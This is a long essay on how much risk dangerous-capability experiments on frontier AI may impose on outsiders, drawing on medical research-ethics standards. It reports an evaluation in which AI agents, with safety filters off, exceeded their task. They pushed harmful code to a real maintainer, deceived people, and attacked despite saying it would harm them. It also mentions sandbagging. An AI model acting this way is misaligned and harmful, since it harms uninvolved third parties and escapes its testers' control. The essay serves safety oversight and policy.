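# Acceptable risk in dangerous-capability experiments on frontier AI models

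## What dangerous-capability experiments are and whom they can harm

A dangerous-capability experiment tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, and usually want the results before the public gets access. To find the worst a model can do, they often switch off the safeguards that ordinary users face. This makes the results more informative, but it also means the test itself can hurt people, including some who have never heard of it. Medical and psychological researchers have worked for decades under rules about how much risk a study may impose, and on whom. AI testers have no agreed equivalent, and very few authors have tried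 to adapt those rules to AI testing.

### The AISI cyber evaluation of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, tests frontier models to find their risks before release. In July 2026 its staff were comparing two cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which an AI agent (a model that works through many steps by itself, using software tools) is given a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the comparison involved 122 runs across seven models, including 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

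AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it too. It also used its access as a trusted testing partner to switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. AISI calls both choices common practice in frontier AI evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also says that running cyber tests without the filters is standard. That paper covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems, though there the internet connection was a mistake.

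Between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond their task and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. By subtraction, Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are unreliable because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity, and later agents used material that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope.

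The person most directly targeted maintained open-source software used by the public. An agent submitted harmful code to the project and tried to deceive the maintainer into accepting it. The same effort included sending real people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the submission, and AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted.

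That finding offers little reassurance. By AISI's own assessment, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Security staff ended all the runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic on 28 July, but the activity had begun three days earlier. Somebody also had to deal with a sustained attempt at deception. A psychologist who tried to deceive a stranger in this way without approval would be in trouble even if no damage followed.

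A follow-up investigation suggests that the testers could not have relied on the model to leave outsiders alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other developers.

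AISI staff had weighed the risk of open internet access for earlier generations of models and judged the trade-off acceptable. By their own account, they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The *Incident Report* does not state the standard behind the earlier judgement, and gives neither a risk threshold nor a rule about who may bear the risk. Most organisations that run such experiments probably don't state their standard either.

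### What the testers do

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment well may not meet this definition, because the user would still need a centrifuge. A good test therefore has to account for who would be using the model, what that person already has, and what still stands in the way. Researchers test for dangerous capabilities in several ways, which differ considerably in how much risk they create.

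In red-teaming, people deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer might spend days trying to get a chatbot to give instructions it should withhold. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes these exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could have done anything with it. The reports also rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could manage using ordinary web search. Outsiders face little danger if the output stays with the tester.

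Capability elicitation means getting the strongest performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, extra training or the removal of safeguards. Researchers need it because a model may score low when it lacks the ability, refuses the question, or underperforms on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats telling these causes apart as part of any reliable measurement. The July evaluation was an elicitation exercise, and it shows that the steps that make the measurement more accurate (better tools, fewer filters, a realistic environment) very often also make an accident worse.

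Some researchers go further and train a model to have a harmful trait in order to study it. A team might teach a model to write flawed code whenever a certain cue appears, then check whether ordinary safety training removes the habit. Researchers often call the result a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice. The risk is small when the model is small and the trait is weak. If the model is highly capable, a better analogy may be gain-of-function research in virology, where scientists give a virus a new ability in order to learn what it would do. The experimenters have then created a new danger and are responsible for keeping it contained.

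Novice studies put people into the experiment. They measure what the field calls uplift, the change in what a person can do that comes from having access to AI. (The word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label.) Vaccaro and colleagues propose a simple ratio:

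U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without AI)

A value of 1 means the model made no difference, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people score zero without the model and above zero with it, the ratio is infinite, which the proposal treats as a warning that the model has enabled someone to do something they couldn't do before. The same team also wants to test the model alone, to check that the humans are contributing anything.

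*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest laboratory study of this sort so far. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished the core sequence, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The ratio of 0.79 is well within chance, but so few people finished that the study could easily have missed a real effect. A study of work done at a computer did find a benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 biology novices on written and programming tasks, and a table of such studies in *A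 Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) puts their gain in accuracy at 4.16 times. Both studies used models that are now more than a year behind the frontier.

Nobody can ethically ask novices to build a weapon, so these studies use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that resemble the dangerous one. Hong and colleagues had participants produce a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes and that is not known to cause disease. This kept people safe but made the test less realistic, and success on a proxy does not always predict success on the real task, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. AISI's testers used an open internet connection, which in effect gave up some safety for realism, although they did not expect it to.

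### How harm reaches people

An experiment can harm people most directly when the model acts on the outside world during the test. In July, those exposed were the maintainer, the others whom the agent contacted, and GitHub, which hosted the project and confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the software's users would have been exposed too. These are all third parties, meaning that they bear an experiment's risks without participating in it. None of them could have consented, because nobody at AISI knew in advance that an agent would pick that project. Companies sometimes agree to let testers attack their systems, and security firms routinely arrange this. But that consent covers only the company that gave it, and an agent with open internet access can also reach people who haven't consented.

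Theft and leaks are a slower route to harm. An evaluator may hold a model with its filters off, a version trained to be harmful, or a set of tools that gets unusually strong performance out of ordinary models, all of which are worth stealing. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data. The damage was minor because the stolen key worked only for models that were already public and, METR believes, no sensitive information got out. METR still treated both events as near-misses. The theft of a key to the configuration that AISI was using in July would have been more serious. A theft puts at risk whoever the thief later decides to attack, which might be a few companies for a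 cyber tool or almost anyone for a model that could really help with a pathogen. In the pathogen case, there is no practical way to ask everyone at risk for permission.

Publishing an experiment can also help attackers. They can learn from the paper that something is possible, which may be the most useful thing for them to know, and they can copy the prompts, training data or method. Unlike the other routes to harm, this one exists even when the experiment works and is written up properly. Publication is also hard to undo, because a paper can't be recalled once people have read it, whereas a tester can shut down a runaway agent within the hour. Before releasing their results, Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes host access-controlled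 registries, so that researchers can commit to a study plan in advance without making it public. The risk of publication again falls on the general public, who have no say in it.

Participants and staff run risks too. A beginner in a biology laboratory can get hurt, and a red-teamer may spend weeks reading vile material. But these risks are ethically easier to deal with, because the people who face them can be told about the danger and can refuse.

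### Risk, consent and ethics review

In research ethics, the risk of a harm depends on how probable and how severe it is. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss. Suppose one experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million, and another has a 1 in 1 billion chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Both have an expected loss of $1,000. Many people feel that the two are not equally acceptable, and much of the disagreement about standards is over whether that feeling is right and what to do about it.

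Research ethicists also ask who gets the benefit. A patient in a drug trial risks side effects, but the drug may help them recover, and that possible benefit offsets some or all of the risk. An extra blood sample taken only for research does nothing for the patient. Net risk is the part of a person's risk that expected benefits to that same person don't offset. Researchers have to justify net risk by the study's social value, meaning the benefit they expect the knowledge to bring to society.

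The software maintainer in the July evaluation stood to gain nothing in particular from being a target. Better knowledge of Mythos 5 may make the internet safer for everyone, including the maintainer, but ethicists don't usually count a share in a general public benefit when they weigh a particular person's risks against benefits. Practically all of the risk to third parties in a dangerous-capability experiment is therefore net risk, and social value alone has to justify it. In medical research, consent normally provides part of the justification. A healthy volunteer in a drug trial may also face pure net risk but has agreed to it, whereas third parties to an AI test are given no choice.

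A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, normally reviews research on people and must approve it before it starts. Whether an AI test comes before an IRB depends largely on two definitions in the Common Rule, the main American regulation on research on people, which covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. Its definition of research is broad enough that plenty of AI testing would qualify. As Marshall University reproduces it, the definition covers any systematic investigation that aims at generalisable knowledge, "including research development, testing, and evaluation".

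Most dangerous-capability research falls outside ethics-board review because it has no human subjects. Stanford's *Human Subject* quotes a definition of a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A language model is not a living individual, so if a study is about the model and no people take part, the board has nothing to review. Researchers routinely apply this reasoning. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety and security of groups of AI agents, answers "N/A" to the item on ethics-board approval in a standard conference checklist, explaining that the study evaluates language models and has no human participants. That answer is correct because the item covers only risks to study participants.

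The Common Rule does not govern AISI, which is British, but applying it to the July case shows how odd the boundary can be. An agent under the testers' control interacted with a real maintainer, and the testers later read the record. On a natural reading of the rule, the maintainer would still not be a human subject, because the testers were gathering information about the agent. If they had planned to study how strangers respond to deception by an AI, the strangers would have been subjects and a committee would have had to approve the plan. The rule would therefore require review of the planned study but not of the unplanned interaction, which nobody had thought through. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a case like this, so this reading is an inference from the rule's text.

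American officials recognise the gap in general terms, though not because of AI. OHRP, the US government's office for research protections, held a workshop on the subject, and the programme (OHRP, 2021) starts from the fact that research can affect third parties who do not meet the definition of human subjects. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the government's advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP, adds that a study's findings as well as its procedures can harm bystanders and communities. It also observes that the regulations barely mention such people, and that review committees regularly consider them anyway, without a clear mandate. But committees can do this only for studies submitted to them, and researchers usually don't have to submit tests that have no participants.

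Participants in a novice study do clearly count as human subjects under the Common Rule, because the investigators recruit living people, assign them to use AI or go without, and measure how they perform. An IRB approved Hong and colleagues' protocol. The participants were adults who gave written consent, completed biosafety training, received hourly pay and could withdraw without losing what they had earned. A separate advisory board was responsible for considering whether the published results might help an attacker, and two of the study's funders had one representative each on it. Neither of the Common Rule's definitions requires such a board. It is a little perverse that 153 consenting adults in a teaching-grade laboratory exercise had formal protection, while the people whom AISI's agents could affect had only the precautions the testers had thought to take.

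### Running a test and releasing a model

Most existing policy on dangerous capabilities covers how to test new models for them and respond to the results, rather than how much risk is acceptable in these experiments. Several large developers have published safety frameworks that name capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy a biological weapon. They then test new models for these capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual progression. A developer may first compare the new model with an older one already judged safe, then check whether it removes a specific bottleneck such as laboratory skill, and if doubts remain, simulate a large part of a complete attack. Developers use the results in deciding on safeguards, further development and release.

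All of this concerns what is allowed after the test. Whether to allow the test itself is a separate question and can have a different answer. A model that is fit for release behind good filters may be unfit for testing with the filters off and internet access on. AISI stressed that the configurations it used in July are not commercially available, which reassures customers but did not help the maintainer. A model that nobody should release might still be safe to study on a sealed network.

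A large part of a test's social value comes from the release decision it informs, so an experiment whose result could not change any decision has much less benefit to justify its risks. A developer who skips a test to protect third parties may end up exposing far more of them by unknowingly releasing a dangerous model. This is the best argument for tolerating some risk in testing, but it does not establish how much risk is acceptable or whether a tester may impose it on people who were never asked.

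There are four main views on how much risk an experiment may impose. Under the strictest, it may expose people to no more than minimal risk, roughly the level of ordinary daily life. Component analysis and the closely related net-risks test require a separate justification for each procedure, so that a valuable study cannot include a needlessly dangerous part. The reasonable-risk standard sets no limit in advance and requires only that the risk be proportionate to the expected benefit. A numerical ceiling would set a maximum for the probability or expected loss of a catastrophe, which no benefit could override.

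## The view that risk must stay minimal

Under the Common Rule, a study poses minimal risk when the anticipated harm or discomfort is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in "routine physical or psychological examinations or tests". The strictest view of acceptable risk holds that an experiment may impose no more than this on anyone who hasn't agreed to it. Most of the writing about this limit concerns children, who cannot consent but whom medical researchers need to study. The people an AI test might affect are mostly adults who could consent but haven't been asked, and the case for protecting them is similar.

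### The definition

The probability and magnitude of harm both count, but the regulation gives no rule for weighing one against the other. The University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks*, a guide for researchers and ethics boards, contrasts a 1 in 10,000 chance of blindness with the same chance of severe stomach pain. A reviewer could reasonably call the first risk more than minimal and the second minimal. Multiplying probability by severity would help only if reviewers had a common scale for the two harms.

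A minimal risk can include a risk of death. *Risk Assessment and Management for Medically Complex Potential Living Kidney Donors* quotes the Royal College of Physicians, which accepts a very remote chance of serious disability or death if it is no greater than the risk of flying as a passenger on a scheduled flight. People who use the term don't always have this in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* cites Paul Ramsey's report that members of the national commission behind the American rules for research on children often spoke as if minimal-risk research carried no chance of serious harm, then demanded guaranteed compensation for serious injuries.

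NHRPAC's *Clarifying Specific Portion of 45 CFR 46 Subpart D*, a report from an advisory committee to the US health department, counts indignities, embarrassments and possible breaches of privacy as harms. An AI agent that deceives a stranger would therefore cause harm in this sense, even if it did no other damage. The committee adds that a research procedure can qualify as minimal risk even if doctors don't use it in check-ups, so long as it is no more dangerous than ordinary life. Without that allowance the definition would be useless for AI, since hardly any AI tests resemble a check-up.

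### A trigger and a ceiling

Regulators use the category of minimal risk partly to decide how much scrutiny a study needs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), review committees can use an expedited procedure for certain kinds of research that involve no more than minimal risk. They may also waive or modify informed consent for some of these studies, according to CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"*, a reference page for clinical researchers. A study of consenting adults that exceeds minimal risk gets a fuller review and may still go ahead.

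For children the category is also a ceiling. If a procedure offers a child no prospect of direct benefit, an American committee can approve it only when the risk is minimal or a "minor increase over minimal risk". The regulations don't specify the size of a minor increase. NHRPAC reads it as just a bit more than the risks of a healthy child's daily life, with no significant threat to the child's health. The eCFR's *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, sets three further conditions:

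- The procedure must be reasonably similar to what the children already go through or can expect to.
- It must be likely to produce knowledge of vital importance about their own disorder or condition.
- The researchers must seek the children's assent and their parents' permission.

In NHRPAC's examples, a committee could approve tests of insulin resistance in obese but otherwise healthy children, because obesity can lead to diabetes and the tests add only a little risk. It should refuse a study that takes bone marrow every month from children with leukaemia when most of the samples serve only research. Because the limit is a ceiling and risk is not weighed against benefits, the committee should refuse the leukaemia study even though it might be scientifically useful and some families might be willing.

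### The case for the limit

A two-year-old can't give the consent that helps to justify a risky study on adults. One response is to forbid any research that endangers a child, as German guidelines did in 1931 (Wendler 2006, *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*). But early studies of how a child's body handles a new drug usually don't help the children who take part, and without them doctors have to guess at doses. The minimal-risk limit is a compromise that lets researchers ask something of people who have not volunteered, as long as the study exposes them to no more risk than ordinary life does.

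The usual defence of this compromise is that research risk replaces other risk. A child who is having blood drawn isn't on a climbing frame at the same moment, so if the two are equally dangerous, the study adds no risk. Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, accepts this for some cases but shows that it fails in others. An experimental drug may still be active when the child leaves the clinic and goes cycling, so the child runs both risks at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the drive to the clinic, which adds a car journey if the family merely postpones its trip to the shops.

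Binik therefore looks for another reason to treat daily risks as a moral benchmark. Nearly everyone accepts these risks without calculating them, and we regard people who can't, such as those with agoraphobia, as having a disorder. Psychologists have found that people overestimate rare causes of death, underestimate common ones, and expect bad things to happen to somebody else. Binik concludes that the size of a risk was never people's main concern, though the findings might instead show that people are mistaken to accept daily risks. Parents deciding whether to take a child to the grocery shop think about time and whether they need groceries, and most would probably still go if they learned the true accident rate. On this account, a community accepts daily risks because they come with a way of life that it values, and it is reasonable to trade some safety for a meaningful life. Medical research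 is also a valuable social project, so it may impose risks in the same range.

The argument explains persuasively why we accept the risks of cars. Its last step is weaker, because accepting a risk for one activity doesn't commit anybody to accepting an equal risk for another. Binik answers this by likening research to projects such as cleaning up a neighbourhood, which people also join for the common good. That seems fair for a well-designed trial of a children's medicine, but it means the social value of the research has to be established before the comparison with daily life can justify the risk.

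Another argument appeals to a duty of easy rescue, which requires people to help when doing so would burden them little and benefit someone else greatly. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) make this argument in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, borrowing Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who can save a child from a shallow pond but would get muddy clothes. Research on existing medical records places a tiny burden on each patient and may help a great many people, so Porsdam Mann and colleagues would allow it without consent. Where the risk is more than minimal, they would allow research without consent only if asking is impossible or impracticable, the public benefit very significantly outweighs the risk, the public is adequately informed, and anyone harmed receives compensation.

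### Other baselines

Binik tests each alternative to the daily-life benchmark against three requirements. A benchmark must apply to children of every age, fit common moral views about how to treat children, and have a good reason behind it.

The second half of the American definition, routine examinations, is the easiest to apply, and some ethicists and international guidelines have preferred to use it alone. Wendler observes that the check-ups American paediatricians recommend for healthy children consist of measuring height, weight and head size and testing sight and hearing, with one heel prick at birth as the only invasive procedure. Limiting research to the risks of these check-ups would rule out practically all studies that pose any net risk. Binik makes the more fundamental objection that a check-up is for the child's own good, so we can learn little from its risks about what a child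 may bear for others.

Charitable activities avoid that problem. Wendler has proposed that children in research should face no more risk than society accepts when they do charity work, such as planting crops or washing cars to raise money. Binik finds this too narrow, since children also promote public health or religious harmony through activities that nobody would call charity. The standard also excludes the youngest children. Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, admits nobody under five and allows only those aged 16 or over to work on its construction sites.

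Terrence Ackerman suggested in 1980 that researchers should look to the family, where parents expose children to small risks for the sake of their moral education, such as the risk of a cut from washing the dishes. But good parents disagree widely about which risks are acceptable. Binik gives the example of John Stuart Mill, whose father had him learning Greek at three and who blamed this training for a severe depression at twenty. Babies are again a problem, because they don't receive a moral education.

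The family baseline has no obvious counterpart for adults unconnected to an experiment, since no one acts as their parent. In computing, the equivalent of a routine examination is a scan of the public internet for exposed machines, which security companies and academics run regularly and most owners never notice. A baseline drawn from that practice would permit a light scan and very little else. The result was roughly as restrictive when paediatric ethicists used the routine check-up as their standard.

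### Objections to daily life as a baseline

On the relative reading, the benchmark for minimal risk is the daily life of whoever is in the study. Researchers could then expose children in a war zone to enormous risks and call those risks minimal. Few people defend this reading in so stark a form, but it still influences judgements. In a survey of ethics-board chairs described below, 6% rated a spinal tap as minimal risk for sick children who had already had many, compared with 2% for healthy children.

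Most official bodies have responded by specifying whose daily life sets the benchmark. NHRPAC uses the normal, healthy, average child, and rejects the idea that a greater risk counts as minimal because some children live with it. South Africa's Medical Research Council refers to daily life "in a stable society". According to the University of Washington's *minimal risk*, the US Defense Department excludes the risks that soldiers, police officers and emergency workers face on duty. Binik, in *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children*, proposes using children who are "not unduly burdened" by their lives, meaning children who fare well. This avoids treating the average as good enough, but a committee then needs a theory of what it means for a child to fare well.

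A fixed limit on risk can still account for differences between people. An MRI scan is harder on a child with a panic disorder than on other children, so the same scan might exceed the limit only for that child. The University of Washington's policy sets the same acceptable level of risk for all groups but estimates the risk according to who is exposed. In practice, this makes the rule stricter for vulnerable people, which seems right.

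Another objection is that a risk can be common without being acceptable. Many children face bullying or abuse, but this doesn't entitle a researcher to bully them. Basing the standard on the lives of children who fare well excludes the worst cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worry that remains even then, which is that we ignore small dangers mainly because we couldn't get through the day otherwise. That is a good reason for a person to stop thinking about traffic, but not for a researcher to add an equal danger for someone else's benefit. Binik replies with the trade-off argument, which explains why daily risks might be acceptable and not just accepted. This reply works better for activities that people could give up but don't than for those they can't avoid.

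The most awkward objection is that people run daily risks for their own benefit. A child takes the bus to school because education is worth the danger, whereas research without direct benefit offers the child nothing comparable. Binik answers that some daily risks mainly benefit others. Children ride along on their parents' work errands, and families sort recycling at some risk of cuts, mostly for the benefit of people not yet born. The limit should then follow the everyday risks we accept even when the person gains nothing. This narrows the baseline, though perhaps not by much, because a car ride is about as dangerous on a parent's errand as on the way to school.

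### How committees apply it

The main evidence on consistency comes from *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, by Shah, Whittle and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2004). Between May and August 2002, the team telephoned the chairs of American ethics boards that reviewed research on children. Of 224 eligible chairs, 188 (84%) took part. The chairs rated the risk of eight procedures carried out purely for research on healthy 11-year-olds, with a few variations. These are some of the results.

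| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10 ml blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography (an electrical test of the muscles) | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

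The rows don't add up to 100% because some chairs answered "don't know". The blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs rated as minimal risk. The allergy test is a routine examination, so on a plain reading of the definition it should have counted as minimal risk, yet 70% of the chairs rated it higher. Some of the disagreement may come from the method, because the chairs answered alone by telephone, without the colleagues and specialists they would normally consult. A full committee might have reached a different view.

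The drug study is the most informative item because the interviewers stated the risk as an exact number and ruled out any other side effects, so nobody had to guess how dangerous the procedure was. Even so, 37% of the chairs were willing to treat the risk as minimal or nearly minimal, while 59% found it too high to approve without a benefit to the child. They must have disagreed about how risky ordinary life is, or about how much risk beyond that is too much.

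Shah and colleagues thought the majority was wrong about this study. They put a child's risk of death from a single rush-hour car trip across town at about 1 in 100,000, the same as the drug study. A year later, David Wendler, who had led the survey, and three other colleagues published estimates of daily risks, also in *JAMA*. They estimated that one of the riskier but still ordinary car trips caused about 0.6 deaths per million for children aged 14 and under, roughly a seventeenth of the earlier figure. If the later estimate is right, the drug study was far more dangerous than a car ride for an 11-year-old, and the 59% had good reason to refuse it. The chairs were still inconsistent with each other, but it is much less clear that they were too cautious.

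The 2005 study revealed another weakness of the standard by showing how much danger it could permit. California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees*, a news summary, reports that children's risk of being hospitalised for an injury runs as high as 1 in 250, and that review boards routinely reject experiments with risks well below those of daily life. The same summary puts the daily risk of accidental death for people aged 15 to 19 at 1 in 100,000. At that rate, accidents would kill about one teenager in 270 every year, so the figure is almost certainly garbled. If the numbers for car crashes are this unreliable after governments have counted them for decades, a baseline for cyberattacks is unlikely to be more reliable.

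### Applying the limit to AI experiments

The rules on minimal risk come from medicine, so applying them to dangerous-capability experiments is an extrapolation. The replacement argument fails here, because a child in a clinic avoids the risks of the playground for that time, whereas a software maintainer targeted by a test agent still faces all the other attackers. Binik's argument applies better, since finding out what frontier models can do is plausibly a valuable social cause. But even minimal-risk research on children normally needs a parent's permission, and NHRPAC insists that families have no obligation to take part, while no one can give permission on behalf of strangers on the internet. The duty of easy rescue fits best, because it could excuse a tester from asking permission from people whose share of the burden is trivial.

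If the benchmark is the ordinary person's exposure to cyberattack, the comparison should be based on risk of harm rather than number of attempts, because the definition of minimal risk is about harm. Most people with an email address receive fraudulent messages, but that does not by itself make one more from a test agent minimal risk. Suppose someone gets five crude messages a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. That person's daily risk is about 1 in 20,000. A single message that a capable agent has tailored to its target, with a 1 in 100 chance of success, carries as much risk as 200 ordinary days. These numbers are invented, but a patient, well-informed deception is much more likely to succeed than a message from a mass mailing.

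A benchmark that consists mostly of crimes is also odd. If one house in a hundred is burgled each year, a criminologist still may not break into houses at half that rate to study locks. People accept the risks of email because email is useful, but that doesn't mean they accept fraud. A better benchmark would be the trouble that comes with any use of computers, such as a faulty update or a few hours without service. Security staff and maintainers of popular software probably face far more attacks than most people. The Defense Department's exclusion of on-duty risks suggests that this extra danger should be left out of the baseline.

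If AI-driven attacks become more common, ordinary life online gets more dangerous, and a limit tied to ordinary life rises with it. If the expected loss from cyberattacks doubled, a test that imposed twice the previously permitted risk would fall just within the new limit, even though the test was no safer and the people it might harm were worse off than before. Developers whose models contributed to the rise would benefit from the looser limit. Paediatric ethicists know the reverse problem. As medical check-ups become gentler, a limit based on check-ups tightens, and research procedures that were once acceptable no longer are.

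The remedies for war zones carry over fairly well. A committee could take its baseline from online life in a society that has attacks reasonably under control, or freeze the baseline at the level of a given year. Binik's account suggests that the baseline should move as long as people go on accepting the risk, though evidence of danger may lead them to reconsider. But most people can hardly give up email or online banking now, so their continued use of it would be weak evidence that they had accepted a rising level of attack. A fixed baseline seems better, though it makes the standard less appealing, because committees could no longer look up the ordinary level of risk and would have to decide what the level should be.

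Under a minimal-risk ceiling, an experiment's benefits cannot justify a higher limit. This rules out the argument that the limit should rise because knowledge of what models can do becomes more valuable as attacks multiply.

A harder problem is deciding whose risk to measure, because researchers can't know in advance who will be affected, as they can in a clinical trial. It makes more sense to take the chance that anyone is attacked, and treat it as though it all fell on one person, than to average the risk over everyone online. Any particular internet user had only a minute chance of becoming a target before AISI's July evaluation, so with averaging even that experiment might pass. Averaging can't be right, because it would also pass a study in which a doctor gave a dangerous injection to one citizen picked at random from sixty million, and no committee would call that minimal risk. In the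 AISI evaluation, the chance that someone would be attacked was about 8% per run, which is far above the risks of ordinary life, however that standard is interpreted.

On that approach, most tests of what a model knows would pass. Asking a model written questions about virology or hacking on a closed system exposes outsiders to little risk beyond the chance that the questions or answers leak. Tests of agents on a sealed network would pass if the seal is reliable, but after the mistaken internet connections in Anthropic's tests, testers need evidence that it is. Participants in novice studies consent, and the ceiling was never meant for them, but outsiders would still need protection from whatever the studies revealed.

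Tests of capable agents with their filters off and live internet access would fail the minimal-risk standard, at least while developers cannot show that the agents leave outsiders alone. They would still fail if the standard allowed a minor increase over minimal risk, because they would lack anyone's permission and a sustained attempt at deception exceeds the risks of daily life by more than a minor amount. These objections would hold even if the tests yielded vital knowledge about a "condition" of software maintainers, namely their constant exposure to attack. One could stretch the word that far, since NHRPAC reads it broadly enough to include poverty and living in a compromised environment.

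The standard handles catastrophes badly because it compares each person's risk with that person's ordinary day and does not account for all the deaths coming at once. An experiment with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing everyone on Earth would be slightly safer for each person than the riskier car trips in the 2005 study.

For more ordinary harms, the standard's main fault is that it is too strict. A ceiling at minimal risk would have ruled out AISI's open internet access, however much the testers stood to learn. They could have used a replica of the internet or targets who had agreed to take part, but the test would have been somewhat less realistic. In medicine, caution has left children understudied. Shah and colleagues noted that about 70% of medicines lacked sufficient data for use in children, so doctors were in effect experimenting on their patients one at a time. American rules allow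 exceptions to the ceiling. After consulting experts and the public, the secretary of health may approve a study that a local board cannot, if it offers a reasonable chance of progress on a serious problem affecting children. AI developers have no equivalent official, so a developer that accepted the ceiling would have to drop any test that exceeded it.

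## The view that each part of an experiment must be justified separately

A ceiling applies to an experiment as a whole, but some ethicists prefer to assess each part separately first. Suppose a trial gives patients a promising cancer drug and also takes five biopsies (tissue samples) that only the researchers need. A committee that weighs everything together may decide that the drug's likely benefit outweighs all the risks, without asking what the fifth biopsy is for. Wendler, in *Risk-Benefit Assessment in Clinical Research*, a set of teaching slides for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), lists this mistake as the "fallacy of the package deal". The drug's benefit can justify the drug's own risks, but not the risks of the biopsies.

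Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, developed a method called component analysis to prevent this, and later refined it with Paul Miller. David Wendler and Franklin Miller then proposed the net-risks test as a replacement. In *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment*, Westra and de Beaufort (2011) argue that the conventional approach is not accurate enough to find every net risk in a study, and that review boards would do best to combine the two newer methods.

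### Component analysis

Weijer published the method in 2000, and a US government advisory commission on bioethics recommended it to review boards the following year. Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues (2012), in *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees*, describe what a committee has to do:

1. Sort the procedures. A procedure is therapeutic if there is good reason to believe that it may benefit the participant directly, as an experimental drug might. An extra blood test that serves only the research is non-therapeutic.
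2. Check that each therapeutic procedure satisfies clinical equipoise, is consistent with competent care, and has risks that are reasonable in relation to its possible benefits for participants.
3. Check that the risks of each non-therapeutic procedure are as low as sound scientific design allows, and reasonable in relation to the knowledge it should produce. If the study involves vulnerable people, the risks may be no more than a minor increase over minimal risk.
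4. Approve the study only if every procedure passes.

*Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* quotes Benjamin Freedman's definition of clinical equipoise, which requires "an honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians about the preferred treatment". If half of all specialists favour surgery for a back problem and half favour exercise, a doctor can assign a patient to either at random, because the profession doesn't consider either treatment worse. If nearly every specialist favoured exercise, assigning a patient to surgery would breach the doctor's duty to that patient.

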